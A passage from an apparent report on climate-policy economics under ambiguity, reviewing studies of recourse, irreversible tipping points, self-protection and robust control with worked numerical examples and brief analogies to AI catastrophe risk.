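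They considered whether the effect was small because the planner could do little about the uncertainty or because the uncertainty did not hurt her much. To test the second explanation, they compared the welfare of planners with ξ = 0 and ξ = 80 in many situations and found almost no difference in most of them. The exceptions had a very high carbon stock and a high, very uncertain climate sensitivity. In those situations, the carbon price responds much more strongly, by up to 33% in one set and almost 150% in another.

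Jensen and Traeger take this to explain why studies of fixed policies find large premia. The inference is weaker than it seems because, according to their slides, the planner chooses the best policy again after "wandering off" the optimal path. The 150% premium therefore applies to a planner who starts in a bad position but can still react, whereas Millner and colleagues' planner can't react at all.

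The effect may also be small because the planner evaluates ambiguity so often. Jensen and Traeger's planner applies φ once a year, to what next year might bring. Most of next year's surprise in temperature is weather, which she treats as ordinary risk. Let $k$ be the weight that Bayes' rule puts on a new observation of climate sensitivity. If welfare is roughly linear over one year's news, $k$ is also the share of the variance in that news that comes from the unknown sensitivity (derived here from their updating rule). If $k$ is 5%, the total ambiguity premium on welfare is at most about a twentieth of what it would be if she learned the true sensitivity all at once. For a planner who evaluates ambiguity every thirty years, with the same facts and the same ξ, the unknown sensitivity would account for 61% of the variance in the first round of news. Jensen and Traeger do say that evaluating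 ambiguity recursively lowers the premium, but they don't separate this from the effect of better policy.

### Room to change course

The intuition behind Jensen and Traeger's explanation is sound, though their test doesn't isolate it. A planner with *recourse* can change policy after learning which model is right, and this limits how bad outcomes can get if the pessimistic model is correct.

Suppose utility equals wealth, φ is the logarithm, and two models are equally likely. The planner ends up with 100 under the good model and 50 under the bad one. The average is 75, but the certainty equivalent is $\sqrt{100\times 50}=70.7$, so ambiguity costs her 4.3. Now suppose she can act later if the bad model proves right, which leaves her with 80 instead of 50. The average is then 90, the certainty equivalent is 89.4, and the cost of ambiguity falls to 0.6.

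Recourse cuts the gap between the models by 60% and the premium by 87%. The premium falls more because, for moderate gaps, it grows with roughly the square of the gap. With ξ = 10, the premium is 21.0 without recourse and 4.8 with it. A strongly averse planner with recourse therefore has about the same ambiguity premium as a mildly averse planner without it.

Recourse has a smaller effect on today's abatement than on the premium. Abatement depends on the adjusted weights, and at ξ = 1 recourse lowers the weight on the bad model from 67% to 56%. The weight's distance from one half falls by two thirds, while the premium falls by 87%. Studies that report the value of a policy will therefore tend to make recourse look more important than studies that report a carbon price.

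Marangoni (2021) found that recourse matters in DICE too. Strategies that respond to observed temperature strongly reduce the largest regrets by avoiding overspending if the climate is less sensitive than expected and excessive warming if it is more sensitive.

Rebonato, Ronzani and Melin (2023), in *Robust management of climate risk damages*, studied a policymaker who doesn't know the true parameters of DICE and can't follow the best path for political or social reasons. Uncertainty about the parameters affects economic outcomes much more for this policymaker than for one on an optimal path, which fits Jensen and Traeger's off-path results. Whether this uncertainty favors steep cuts depends on which parameters are uncertain. If the policymaker is unsure about economic growth or the cost of abatement, a gradual increase in abatement beats a rapid one, and this ranking holds under ambiguity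 aversion and under several decision rules that ignore probabilities. Even a little uncertainty about the damage function, however, makes rapid abatement a serious option. Rapid abatement becomes the better choice at a damage exponent very close to the one in DICE.

Romero-Wilcock and Wieners (2026), in *Sensible climate policy in years of (still) uncertain climate sensitivity*, are more doubtful about the value of adapting policy as estimates of climate sensitivity improve. They used an agent-based model, which simulates many interacting firms and households instead of one planner. Under five mixes of policy instruments, they varied whether policymakers adapt and whether they plan for the expected sensitivity or the 99th percentile. Adapting made little difference unless the true sensitivity was very high, and they expect it to matter even less the longer policy remains inadequate.

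This is less of a contradiction than it appears, because an ambiguity-averse planner gives extra weight to the case of very high sensitivity. Recourse can therefore shrink the ambiguity premium even if it's rarely used. The point about delay is more worrying for Jensen and Traeger, who assume that future planners will respond optimally. If those planners start too late or choose poor instruments, the bad outcome moves back toward 50.

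### Committing to one path

*Using CMIP6 temperature emulators for optimal climate policy under model uncertainty* (Römer, Huang and Römer, 2025) builds fast approximations of 31 large climate models and connects each to an economy based on DICE. The planner chooses one optimal path for saving and abatement in advance and never revises it.

They justify this partly by the amount of computation required and partly by how slow learning is. Temperatures fluctuate for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, so a few decades of data may not help much in identifying which climate model is right. They argue that a model that reproduces the past poorly may still describe a way the climate could have gone.

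Römer and colleagues optimise for each climate model separately and find that the best year to stop emissions entirely ranges from 2050 to 2120. A planner who weights the models equally and is neutral to ambiguity stops in 2075. They introduce ambiguity aversion by letting the weights move away from equality, with a penalty of κ per unit of relative entropy. This κ is the penalty θ of robust control. Because their planner commits once, this ranks policies in the same order as a smooth model with $\varphi(x)=-e^{-x/\kappa}$. Absolute ambiguity aversion is then constant at 1/κ, so the prudence term would equal one and the whole effect would be due to pessimism.

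At κ = 5, the strongest aversion Römer and colleagues consider, abatement in 2020 is over 10% higher than for the neutral planner, and emissions stop in 2060 instead of 2075. This change is much more noticeable than the one Jensen and Traeger find. But Römer and colleagues also use a damage function in which 5°C of warming reduces output by about 18% (calculated here), nearly three times as much as in the standard DICE function. They know of no evidence that determines κ, and its meaning depends on the units of utility, so matching κ = 5 to a value of ξ would require further work.

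The result also depends on how much weight the planner gives each climate model. Römer and colleagues first weighted the models equally, then by how closely each reproduces temperatures from 1900 to 2014. The second set of weights gives the hottest models less influence, and ambiguity aversion then has a strong effect only at κ = 5. A good deal of the effect therefore depends on equal weighting, as it may in Millner and colleagues' results too.

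### Damage, recourse and aversion compared

Millner and colleagues find a large effect when they use Weitzman's damage function, whose steep term has an exponent of 6.75. Jensen and Traeger find a small effect, but they don't use that function, and their steepest case is cubic. Both groups use the same quadratic function in their standard runs, and both find that ambiguity aversion hardly matters there, although Millner and colleagues fix policy and Jensen and Traeger optimize it. Recourse therefore isn't needed to explain the disagreement. The degree of aversion can't explain it either, because Jensen and Traeger use higher values of ξ and still find the smaller effect.

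An invented example compares the three factors. Warming is either 3°C or 6°C. The chance of 6°C is 5% in one model and 30% in the other, and both models seem equally plausible. Utility has η = 2. With recourse, later action limits the hotter outcome to 4.5°C at no cost. The table gives the ambiguity premium as a percentage of consumption without climate damage.

| Damage function | Recourse | ξ = 10 | ξ = 80 | Maxmin |
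|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | No | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| DICE | Yes | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Weitzman | No | 2.8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Weitzman | Yes | 0.11 | 0.72 | 1.4 |

At ξ = 10 and without recourse, the steeper damage function multiplies the premium by about 70. Recourse then reduces it by a factor of 25. With DICE damages, recourse matters much less in absolute terms because there is little damage to avoid. The numbers would change with other temperatures or a realistic cost for late action, but the pattern makes sense because steep damage creates a large gap between the models, and recourse narrows it by keeping the climate off the steep part of the curve. Damage curvature is therefore the main source of the disagreement, and the size of its effect depends on recourse.

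Work with a different decision rule also points to the importance of uncertainty about climate damage. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual goal of maximizing the expected outcome with an aversion to regret, the shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight. This led to faster emission cuts, which they attribute to uncertainty about future economic and social conditions and about the size and shape of climate damage. Regret aversion differs from ambiguity aversion, so their result can't be used to estimate the size of ξ's effect. But it suggests that studies of climate sensitivity alone leave out much of what makes weak policy dangerous.

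The degree of aversion matters most in the move from the smooth rule to maxmin. With DICE damages and no recourse, going from ξ = 10 to maxmin raises the premium about 22-fold, though only to 0.87%. In *Discounting the Future*, Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen (2024) find that ambiguity aversion strongly affects what society should pay to avoid climate risk. Jensen and Traeger group an earlier version of that work with the robust-control and maxmin studies, whose large premia they attribute to extreme aversion. That may partly explain the result, but the decision rule is not the only cause, because Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen also add random climate disasters to their model, and a sudden disaster gives the planner less chance to react than slow warming does.

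## Irreversible climate thresholds with unknown odds

If the planet warms slowly, a planner can still limit the damage by cutting emissions harder later. But some changes in the climate cannot be reversed on any timescale that matters for policy, even by cooling the planet again. Thawing permafrost could release its methane, for example, or the land and oceans could begin to absorb less carbon. These changes are known as *tipping points*, and nobody knows at what temperatures they begin.

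*Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds an unknown threshold of this kind to the DICE model. This is probably the closest climate economics has come to the AI decision, because in both cases the bad event happens at most once, is irreversible and has odds nobody can measure.

### The model

The planner knows what crossing the threshold would do, but not at what temperature the threshold is. In one version, crossing it raises climate sensitivity from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C. In the other, crossing it slows the removal of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere by 25, 50 or 75%. Every temperature between the highest reached so far and an upper limit $\bar T$ is equally likely to be the threshold. The main case sets $\bar T$ at 4.27°C above the 1900 level, so a planner in 2005 expects the threshold at 2.5°C.

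The *hazard* $h$ is the chance of crossing within the next year. If the temperature $T$ is rising, it equals

$$h=\frac{T_{t+1}-T_t}{\bar T-T_t}$$

and if the temperature is steady or falling, it is zero. Warming of 0.02°C in a year carries a hazard of about 0.6% at the 2005 temperature and 1.6% at 3°C (calculated here). The hazard rises because every temperature that proves safe leaves fewer places where the threshold could be.

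Let $V_1$ be welfare from some date onward if the planet has already crossed the threshold, and $V_0$ welfare if it has not, both under the best policy from then on. After a crossing, only ordinary risk remains, so $V_1$ satisfies the usual equation, in which welfare is this year's utility plus discounted expected welfare next year. Before a crossing, the planner solves

$$V_0(S_t)=\max_{x_t}\Big\{u(x_t,S_t)+\beta_t\,\mathbb E\Big[\varphi^{-1}\Big((1-h)\,\varphi\big(V_0(S_{t+1})\big)+h\,\varphi\big(V_1(S_{t+1})\big)\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

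Here $S_t$ describes the economy and climate in year $t$, $x_t$ is the choice of consumption and abatement, $\beta_t$ is the discount factor, and the expectation is over random yearly temperatures. Lemoine and Traeger solve for $V_1$ first, then use it to find $V_0$.

The function φ applies directly to the two outcomes, crossing the threshold and not crossing it. In effect, each possible threshold temperature is a separate model, and $h$ is the total weight on the models in which next year's warming crosses the threshold. The equation doesn't include disagreement among experts about the size of $h$.

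### Two ways a threshold changes the cost of a ton

Write $V_{\text{eff}}$ for the value of the expression $\varphi^{-1}(\cdot)$ above, which is the sure level of welfare that the planner would accept in place of the gamble. Suppose one more ton of carbon dioxide lowers $V_0$ by $d_0$, lowers $V_1$ by $d_1$, and raises the hazard by $h'$. Its cost in future welfare is then, in simplified notation,

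$$(1-h)\frac{\varphi'(V_0)}{\varphi'(V_{\text{eff}})}\,d_0\;+\;h\,\frac{\varphi'(V_1)}{\varphi'(V_{\text{eff}})}\,d_1\;+\;h'\,\frac{\varphi(V_0)-\varphi(V_1)}{\varphi'(V_{\text{eff}})}$$

Without a threshold, the cost would be $d_0$. A threshold changes this cost in two ways. Emissions change the chance of crossing, which gives the last term, the *marginal hazard effect*. A ton may also do more or less harm after a crossing than before it, which gives the *differential welfare impact*. For an ambiguity-neutral planner, the differential welfare impact equals $h(d_1-d_0)$.

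The differential welfare impact can also encourage risk-taking. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of an indebted country in a monetary union. More debt makes investors more likely to lose confidence, which is a reason to borrow less. But if the country expects creditors to forgive part of its debt after a crisis, the last euro borrowed would cost it less in a crisis, which weakens the incentive to borrow less.

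In the climate simulations, the current year's differential welfare impact is too small to plot, and the marginal hazard effect is larger. Ambiguity aversion shrinks the first and strengthens the second. The largest contribution, which the equation includes in $d_0$, comes from how today's emissions change the chance of crossing a threshold in later years.

### The ambiguity multiplier

An ambiguity-neutral planner values a small cut in the hazard at $V_0-V_1$ per unit. Dividing the averse planner's value by this amount gives what Lemoine and Traeger call the ambiguity multiplier:

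$$M=\frac{\varphi(V_0)-\varphi(V_1)}{(V_0-V_1)\,\varphi'(V_{\text{eff}})}$$

If $M$ is above one, ambiguity aversion makes the planner willing to give up more to reduce the hazard. With $V_0=1$, $V_1=0.5$ and logarithmic φ (ξ = 1), $V_{\text{eff}}=0.5^h$ and $M\approx1.386\times0.5^h$. The table, calculated for this report, also shows results for a more averse planner.

| Hazard | Multiplier, ξ = 1 | Multiplier, ξ = 10 |
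|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.38 | 15.2 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 1.40 |
| 30% | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 47% | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 60% | 0.91 | 0.20 |

So ambiguity aversion raises the willingness to pay for a lower hazard only if the hazard is small to begin with. The reason is easiest to see from the two ends of the scale. If the hazard is zero, both planners are sure of $V_0$, and if it is 100%, both are sure of $V_1$. Going from one end to the other therefore costs them the same in total. The averse planner loses more of it early, because even a small chance of disaster spoils a nearly safe position. With less left to lose, the same planner then cares less about each further increase. (It follows that the multiplier averages exactly one over all hazards from 0 to 100%.)

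Stronger aversion makes this pattern more extreme. The critical hazard, at which the multiplier equals one, falls from 47% at ξ = 1 to about 14% at ξ = 10. It also depends on the size of the loss: if crossing the threshold reduces welfare by 10% instead of 50%, the critical hazard at ξ = 10 is about 42%. Under Lemoine and Traeger's approximation for small losses, it is near 50%.

Annual climate hazards are far below any of these levels, which is why Lemoine and Traeger find that ambiguity aversion always strengthens the marginal hazard effect. But the multiplier holds $V_0$ equal across planners, and ambiguity aversion also lowers $V_0$ if crossings remain possible in later years. Suppose the hazard is 1.3% a year for a hundred years, and only whether the world ends the century at 1 or 0.5 matters. The total chance of crossing is 73%. With logarithmic φ, the ambiguity-averse planner would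 pay 16% less than the neutral one to reduce this year's hazard (derived here), even though that hazard is small.

That example leaves out discounting and the utility people enjoy before a crossing, both of which make later hazards less important. Lemoine and Traeger's simulations include both, along with the effect of aversion on $V_0$, and find that ambiguity aversion raises the carbon tax in every case. Still, a small yearly hazard doesn't by itself guarantee that result.

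### The effect on the carbon tax

In the working paper, the best carbon tax for 2015 without a threshold is close to $10 per ton of carbon dioxide. The strongest feedback threshold raises it to $13.50, and the strongest carbon-sink threshold raises it to $14. Both of these figures assume no ambiguity aversion. The feedback threshold matters more later in the century. A planner who crosses it while carbon dioxide is still low can prevent much of the extra warming by cutting emissions sharply, but at high concentrations such cuts come too late.

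With the strongest feedback threshold, the best policy also lowers peak warming from 3.3°C to 2.8°C on a path that happens never to cross it. Under the model's assumption about where the threshold lies, this cuts the chance of crossing by the peak from about 73% to about 58% (calculated here), so crossing is still more likely than not.

Ambiguity aversion raises the carbon tax only slightly. Lemoine and Traeger increase their aversion coefficient from 2, which is neutral in their model, to 100 (ξ = 98, converted here). For the medium thresholds, this raises the 2015 tax by 6%. The 2050 tax rises by 12% with the feedback threshold and 7% with the carbon-sink threshold. Over the whole range, the near-term tax varies by less than $2 per ton and peak temperature by less than 0.2°C. These effects are about as small as those Jensen and Traeger find for climate sensitivity. The published version,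 *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016), also finds that ambiguity aversion raises the tax "only by a small amount".

The threshold adds at most about $4 to a tax of $10, so a 6% increase in the total tax means that extreme ambiguity aversion raises the threshold's contribution by at least a fifth (calculated here). The percentage increase in the total is smaller because most of the tax reflects gradual warming, to which φ does not apply.

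Simply knowing less about the threshold, by contrast, can lead an ambiguity-neutral planner to do less. With the strong thresholds, the 2015 tax reaches $16.50 if $\bar T$ is 3°C, but it falls back toward its level without a threshold as $\bar T$ rises toward 9°C. A wider range makes each step of warming less likely to cross the threshold, and it puts more of the possible thresholds at temperatures the planner would never reach.

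The climate planner can also bring the hazard to zero by stopping the rise in temperature. In a version of the model where temperature responds immediately to emissions, the best policy holds temperature constant for most of a century at the highest level known to be safe. In the full model, where warming lags behind emissions, the best policy has no such plateau. But the planner still has a safe place to stop, which the AI decision lacks as long as the background hazard continues.

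### When the payment comes

Economists call an effort that makes a loss less likely *self-protection* and one that makes it smaller *self-insurance*. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, cutting emissions to reduce the chance of crossing a climate threshold is self-protection, and cutting them to be better off after a crossing is self-insurance.

Ambiguity aversion leads people to self-insure more, meaning they do more to reduce the size of a possible loss, provided that the uncertain probability belongs to a bad outcome and the other outcomes keep fixed relative odds. Snow (2011) showed this for two outcomes in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, and Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) extended the result to more outcomes in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*. A smaller loss narrows the gap between the expected utilities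 under the different models, because the models differ only in how likely the loss is.

Alary and colleagues find that, under common assumptions, ambiguity aversion reduces self-protection. They consider an effort that lowers the probability of a loss by the same amount in every model. The person pays for it whether or not the loss occurs, but the payment hurts more if it does, because the person is then poorer. Ambiguity aversion puts more weight on the models in which the loss is likely, so the payment seems more painful while its benefit stays the same.

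The answer changes if the person pays before the uncertain period begins. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger 2014) gives the example of someone who exercises when young to avoid a heart attack in old age. The person makes the effort when there is no danger, so pessimism about the future doesn't make it more painful. Only the prudence effect from the earlier discussion of two-period abatement remains, so willingness to pay rises with ambiguity aversion if absolute ambiguity aversion falls as expected utility rises.

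A hypothetical example shows both results. A person's wealth is 100 but may fall to 25, and their utility is the square root of wealth. One model puts the chance of loss at 10% and the other at 30%. If the payment and the loss come in the same period, a person with ξ = 10 would pay 4% less than an ambiguity-neutral person to slightly reduce the chance of loss. If the payment comes one period before the loss, they would pay 1.4% more.

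Climate policy mostly fits Berger's case, because the costs come decades before the worst damage. But under the preferences climate economists usually assume, with relative risk aversion above one, prudence has the opposite effect, so a uniform cut in the chance of catastrophe would be worth slightly less to an ambiguity-averse planner, even if the cost is paid in advance.

Berger's result contains no critical hazard, which seems to conflict with Lemoine and Traeger, but the planner faces a different ambiguity in each. Berger's models differ in the probability of the loss, and the effort lowers that probability in every model. Lemoine and Traeger's models differ in where the threshold is, so slightly less warming helps only in the models where the threshold lies just ahead, and in those it prevents the crossing completely.

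This comparison of the two approaches again uses $V_0=1$, $V_1=0.5$ and logarithmic φ, with an average hazard of 60%. The average now comes from two equally plausible models, with hazards of 30% and 90%. The table, calculated for this report, shows an averse planner's willingness to pay for a small cut in the average hazard, relative to a neutral planner's.

| Where the cut comes from | Payment relative to neutral |
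|---|---|
| The same cut under both models | 1.02 |
| A cut in proportion to each model's hazard | 1.13 |
| A cut only under the 90% model | 1.24 |
| A cut only under the 30% model | 0.80 |
| φ applied directly to crossing and not crossing | 0.91 |

Ambiguity aversion can therefore favour caution even at a hazard of 60%, if the disagreement is about the hazard itself and safety effort works at least as well under the pessimistic model. The rule that ambiguity aversion supports hazard reduction only at low hazards depends on how Lemoine and Traeger model the unknown, so it needs checking before anyone applies it to the much larger hazards that some people attribute to AI.

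### A catastrophe settled on a single date

Berger and colleagues take the approach based on expert disagreement. They put the experts' probabilities for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation into DICE, where a collapse permanently reduces output by 20%. The planner learns in 2100 whether it has happened, so the model has one decisive date instead of a small chance of collapse each year.

The planner has separate coefficients for aversion to risk (ρ) and aversion to uncertainty about which expert is right (μ). The planner is ambiguity-neutral if the two are equal and ambiguity-averse if μ is higher.

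| Planner | Social cost of carbon, 2015 ($ per ton of CO₂) | Extra cut in emissions, 2010–2100 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE, no catastrophe | 17.7 | – | 3.1°C |
| Catastrophe, ρ = 1, μ = 1 (neutral) | 20.8 | 15.3% | 2.89°C |
| Catastrophe, ρ = 1, μ = 10 (averse) | 21.5 | 18.8% | 2.84°C |
| Catastrophe, ρ = 10, μ = 10 (neutral) | 27.0 | 42.4% | 2.50°C |

The table supports a weaker claim than Berger and colleagues' conclusion that model uncertainty raises abatement significantly. With ρ = 1, the ambiguity premium is 70 cents, or about 3% of the carbon price. The possibility of the catastrophe adds over four times as much, even for a neutral planner. The highest price in the table, $27, is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk but has no extra dislike of ambiguity.

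In their sensitivity tests, the effect grows much faster than the loss from a collapse. With ρ = 4, raising μ from 0 to 10 reduces emissions by 1.3% if a collapse costs 10% of output, 8.1% if it costs 20%, and 19.8% if it costs 30%. These figures overstate the effect of ambiguity aversion, because a planner with μ below 4 prefers ambiguity. Lemoine and Traeger's multiplier has a similar property. When the hazard is small and the loss is not too large, the extra amount that an ambiguity-averse planner would pay grows roughly with the square of the loss.

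The 20% figure for the loss is therefore crucial. Berger and colleagues take it from the average size of past economic disasters, which has little to do with the Atlantic, and call it "rather speculative". They also find that raising μ from 0 to 10 has a larger effect if the catastrophe comes sooner. It reduces emissions up to 2075 by 8.5% if the decisive date is 2075, but by only 3.5% if it is 2125.

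### What an uncertainty premium measures

Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, reports much larger numbers. In his model, not knowing where a tipping point lies adds 12% to 50% to the social cost of carbon. For tipping points below 2.5°C of warming, it adds $20 to $40 per ton of carbon equivalent. At the end of 2025, Titton was still revising the paper for a journal.

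Titton calculates his premium by comparing a planner who doesn't know the tipping point with one who has complete information. The premium therefore includes the cost of not knowing, which even an ambiguity-neutral planner would bear, so it is not an ambiguity premium in the sense used here. An earlier abstract of the paper describes a wishful planner, who wrongly believes the tipping point is remote and delays abatement, and a cautious one, who wrongly believes it is imminent. The abstract reports that uncertainty costs up to 2.36% of world output and that caution is cheaper than gambling. That comparison depends on which mistake costs more and doesn't require a concave φ.

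Lemoine and Traeger's results suggest the same division, since the threshold adds far more to their near-term tax than ambiguity aversion does. Their thresholds are simplified, like most in this literature. Berger (2023), in *Prise en compte de l'incertitude et impacts économiques des points de bascule*, cites a review that found 52 papers on the economics of climate tipping points, most of them highly stylized. He considers most existing estimates too low. *Costly tipping points*, a note by one of the review's authors, reports their estimate of a 10% chance that tipping points more than double the social cost of carbon. A larger loss from crossing a threshold would also raise the ambiguity premium, which grows faster than the loss.

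In Titton's model, discovering the tipping point early lowers the premium by only 9%. He concludes that emission cuts in the coming decades remain crucial to limiting the risk.

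## Robust control and the price of carbon

The planners described so far choose from a list of models, such as published distributions for climate sensitivity or possible temperatures for a threshold. But every model on the list could be wrong. In robust control, which Hansen and Sargent adapted from control theory, the planner allows for this by looking for a policy that would still do reasonably well if the truth lay near a reference model.

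### Distorting the model at a price

Suppose a policy yields utility $V$, which depends on luck, and the reference model gives a probability for each level of $V$. The imagined opponent multiplies each probability by a factor $m$, keeping the total at one. The opponent wants expected utility to be as low as possible, but must pay the planner θ for every unit of relative entropy, which here equals $\mathbb E[m\log m]$ and is zero if the opponent changes nothing. The planner values the policy at what remains after the opponent's best move:

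$$\min_{m\ge 0,\;\mathbb E[m]=1}\Big\{\mathbb E[mV]+\theta\,\mathbb E[m\log m]\Big\}=-\theta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-V/\theta}\big]$$

The opponent's best choice is $m^*=e^{-V/\theta}/\mathbb E[e^{-V/\theta}]$, an exponential tilt toward bad outcomes. If one outcome is worse than another by θ, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e$, or about 2.7.

A hypothetical policy gives a utility of 100 with 90% probability and 50 with 10% probability, so its expected utility is 95. At θ = 50, the opponent raises the probability of the bad outcome to 23%. This lowers expected utility to 88.4 and incurs a penalty of 3.7, so the planner values the policy at their sum, 92.1. Raising the probability to 30% would lower expected utility by another 3.4 but add 4.0 to the penalty, so the opponent stops at 23%.

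| θ | Distorted chance of the bad outcome | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no fear) | 10% | 95.0 |
| 50 | 23% | 92.1 |
| 20 | 58% | 85.0 |
| 10 | 94% | 72.4 |
| Near zero | 100% | 50.0 |

As θ approaches zero, the planner looks only at the worst outcome that the reference model allows. But the opponent can't add outcomes, so a catastrophe with zero probability in the reference model keeps zero probability at every θ. Robust control therefore offers no protection against events that nobody has imagined.

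θ has the same units as utility, so a value of θ means little until we know the scale of $V$.

The formula is simpler for sudden events. If an event has a small yearly chance $\lambda$ and would change welfare from $V$ to $V'$, the opponent changes its chance to $\lambda e^{-(V'-V)/\theta}$. An event that lowers welfare by $\theta$ becomes 2.7 times as likely, and one that raises it by $\theta$ becomes 63% less likely.

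### Which model is right, and whether any of them is

Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020), in *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, distinguish ambiguity from *misspecification*, meaning flaws in the models themselves that nobody has identified. The exponential formula can handle both, but under ambiguity the opponent can only move weight between models, while under misspecification it can change the probabilities inside each model.

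The difference can be very large. Suppose the 10% chance in the example is the average of two equally plausible models, one with a 5% chance of the bad outcome and the other with 15%. At θ = 20, an opponent who can only move weight between the models raises the chance to 10.6%, and could not raise it above 15% at any θ. An opponent who can change the models raises it to 58%. The same θ can therefore represent mild or severe doubt, so a planner who doubts both the weights and the models needs a separate penalty for each.

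Barnett and colleagues point out that the ambiguity version is a form of the smooth model with an exponential φ. Jensen and Traeger's planner applies φ to welfare one year ahead, whereas Barnett and colleagues follow Hansen and Miao (2018) and apply it to the *rate* at which welfare changes under each model.

This choice affects the size of the premium. Suppose the models disagree about the rate of change with variance $s^2$, and the planner evaluates ambiguity every ε years. If the planner applies the exponential to the level of welfare, ambiguity lowers the planner's valuation by about $\varepsilon s^2/2\theta$ a year, which vanishes as the steps get shorter. The reduction is about $s^2/2\theta$ a year, however short the steps are, if the planner applies the exponential to the rate instead (both derived here). Some of the gap between these economists' large premia and Jensen and Traeger's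 small ones may therefore come from how they set up the decision rule.

### How much distortion is plausible

The formula does not determine θ. One way to choose it is to ask how easily data could distinguish the distorted model from the reference model. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two models generates some data. A statistician sees the data and picks the model that makes them more likely. The *detection-error probability* is the chance that the statistician picks the wrong one. At 50%, the data do not help tell the models apart. If it is close to zero, the planner has little reason to fear the distorted model, because data would soon rule it out. A planner might choose the smallest θ that keeps this probability above, say, 20%.

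For ordinary yearly fluctuations, if shocks are normally distributed and the opponent shifts their mean by $h$ standard deviations, the probability of error after $N$ years is $\Phi(-|h|\sqrt N/2)$, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, report shifts of about 0.10 and 0.18 standard deviations in the growth of productive capital, for two levels of fear. These cut growth by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. If the shifts stayed constant, a statistician with 60 years of data would still be wrong 36% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second (calculated here), so a reasonable planner could worry about either.

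The method works badly for an event that can happen only once. Suppose the reference model gives a technological breakthrough a constant yearly chance and a median wait of 33 years, and the opponent halves that chance. A statistician who watched for 20 years and then guessed which model was true would be wrong 42% of the time. Watching longer could never bring the error below 37.5%, because there is only one arrival date to observe. Even if the opponent cut the chance to a tenth, the error after 20 years would be 35% (all error rates calculated here). Detection error therefore rules out few values of θ for a single event, and the choice is mostly a matter of judgement.

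Barnett and colleagues mention detection errors only in a footnote in their 2020 paper. In both that paper and their 2026 paper, they leave the value of θ open and publish the distorted probabilities so that readers can decide whether the fears behind a policy seem reasonable.

### How much of the carbon price is uncertainty

The 2020 paper covers uncertainty about both the climate and the damage from warming. Across the climate models it uses, a trillion tons of carbon warms the planet by 1.72°C on average, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.88°C and 2.52°C. The planner gives equal weight to two damage functions. One is close to Nordhaus's estimates, with a loss of about 2% of income at 3°C, and the other is much steeper at high temperatures. Barnett and colleagues leave concern about misspecification out of all their calculations, so the numbers reflect ambiguity only.

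They split the social cost of carbon by holding the planner's emissions path fixed and pricing the same extra ton twice, first with the distorted probabilities and then with the original ones. The difference is the uncertainty component, which makes up roughly half of the total.

This component differs from the ambiguity premium defined earlier, because an ambiguity-neutral planner would choose a different emissions path. The two can be compared using the results for a second type of damage, in which warming slows economic growth. Prices are in dollars per ton of carbon and emissions in billions of tons of carbon a year.

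| Year | Carbon price, neutral | Carbon price, averse | Uncertainty component | Emissions, neutral | Emissions, averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 411 | 209 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 708 | 1,168 | 590 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1,996 | 3,244 | 1,638 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

In year 0, the uncertainty component is $209 per ton of carbon, but ambiguity aversion raises the price by only $171, or about $47 per ton of carbon dioxide. The increase is smaller than the component because the averse planner emits less, so an extra ton does less harm on that path even at the original probabilities. The $171 ambiguity premium is 71% of the neutral price, compared with a few percent in most of the smooth-ambiguity studies.

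The distorted probabilities behind this premium are fairly close to the original ones, with a relative entropy between 0.15 and 0.19. If someone were told the true climate and damage parameters and had to say whether the original or the distorted distribution had produced them, they would be wrong at least 34% of the time (calculated here from a standard inequality). Fairly modest changes in probability can therefore double the price of an extra ton if the damage is steep enough.

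The damage estimates are weaker. Barnett and colleagues take them from a study of how temperature affects growth across countries, and they doubt that evidence from hot, poor countries applies to the rest of the world. Even the neutral planner in this version initially emits only 2.4 billion tons of carbon, about a quarter of actual emissions. Barnett and colleagues call the results extreme and recommend better research on damage.

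Uncertainty about the climate and uncertainty about damage also reinforce each other. A sensitive climate matters more if damage is steep, so the opponent shifts the climate distribution further under the steep damage function than under the mild one. As a result, a planner who gives equal weight to the two damage functions follows nearly the same emissions path as one who is certain that damage is steep. The distorted weight on mild damage is still 42% after a century, but by then the planner combines steep damage with a very pessimistic view of the climate.

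Governments often compute the carbon price in separate parts, one from climate scientists and one from economists. Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021) argue in *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy* that if the planner is averse to ambiguity, the weight he gives each climate model depends on how much damage warming would do, so climate scientists cannot finish their part before the economic part is done. They also argue that the search for a single correct discount rate is ill-posed under ambiguity, because the adjustment for uncertainty belongs in the probabilities.

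Their working paper combines nine models of how emissions change atmospheric carbon with 16 models of how that carbon changes temperature. The timing of warming is mostly similar across the 144 combinations, peaking about a decade after an emission and then staying nearly flat. The amount of warming varies, and the temperature models account for more of that variation than the carbon models.

In the working paper, the planner also learns how steep damage will be at higher temperatures, through an event that occurs at some point between 1.5 and 2°C of warming. The event's yearly chance rises from about 2% at 1.6°C to about a third at 1.9°C. An early event is worse because damage then starts to steepen at a lower temperature. The planner in the 2020 paper never learns this and always has to prepare for all the possibilities, which probably makes the premium in that paper larger.

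### Paying for a clean technology

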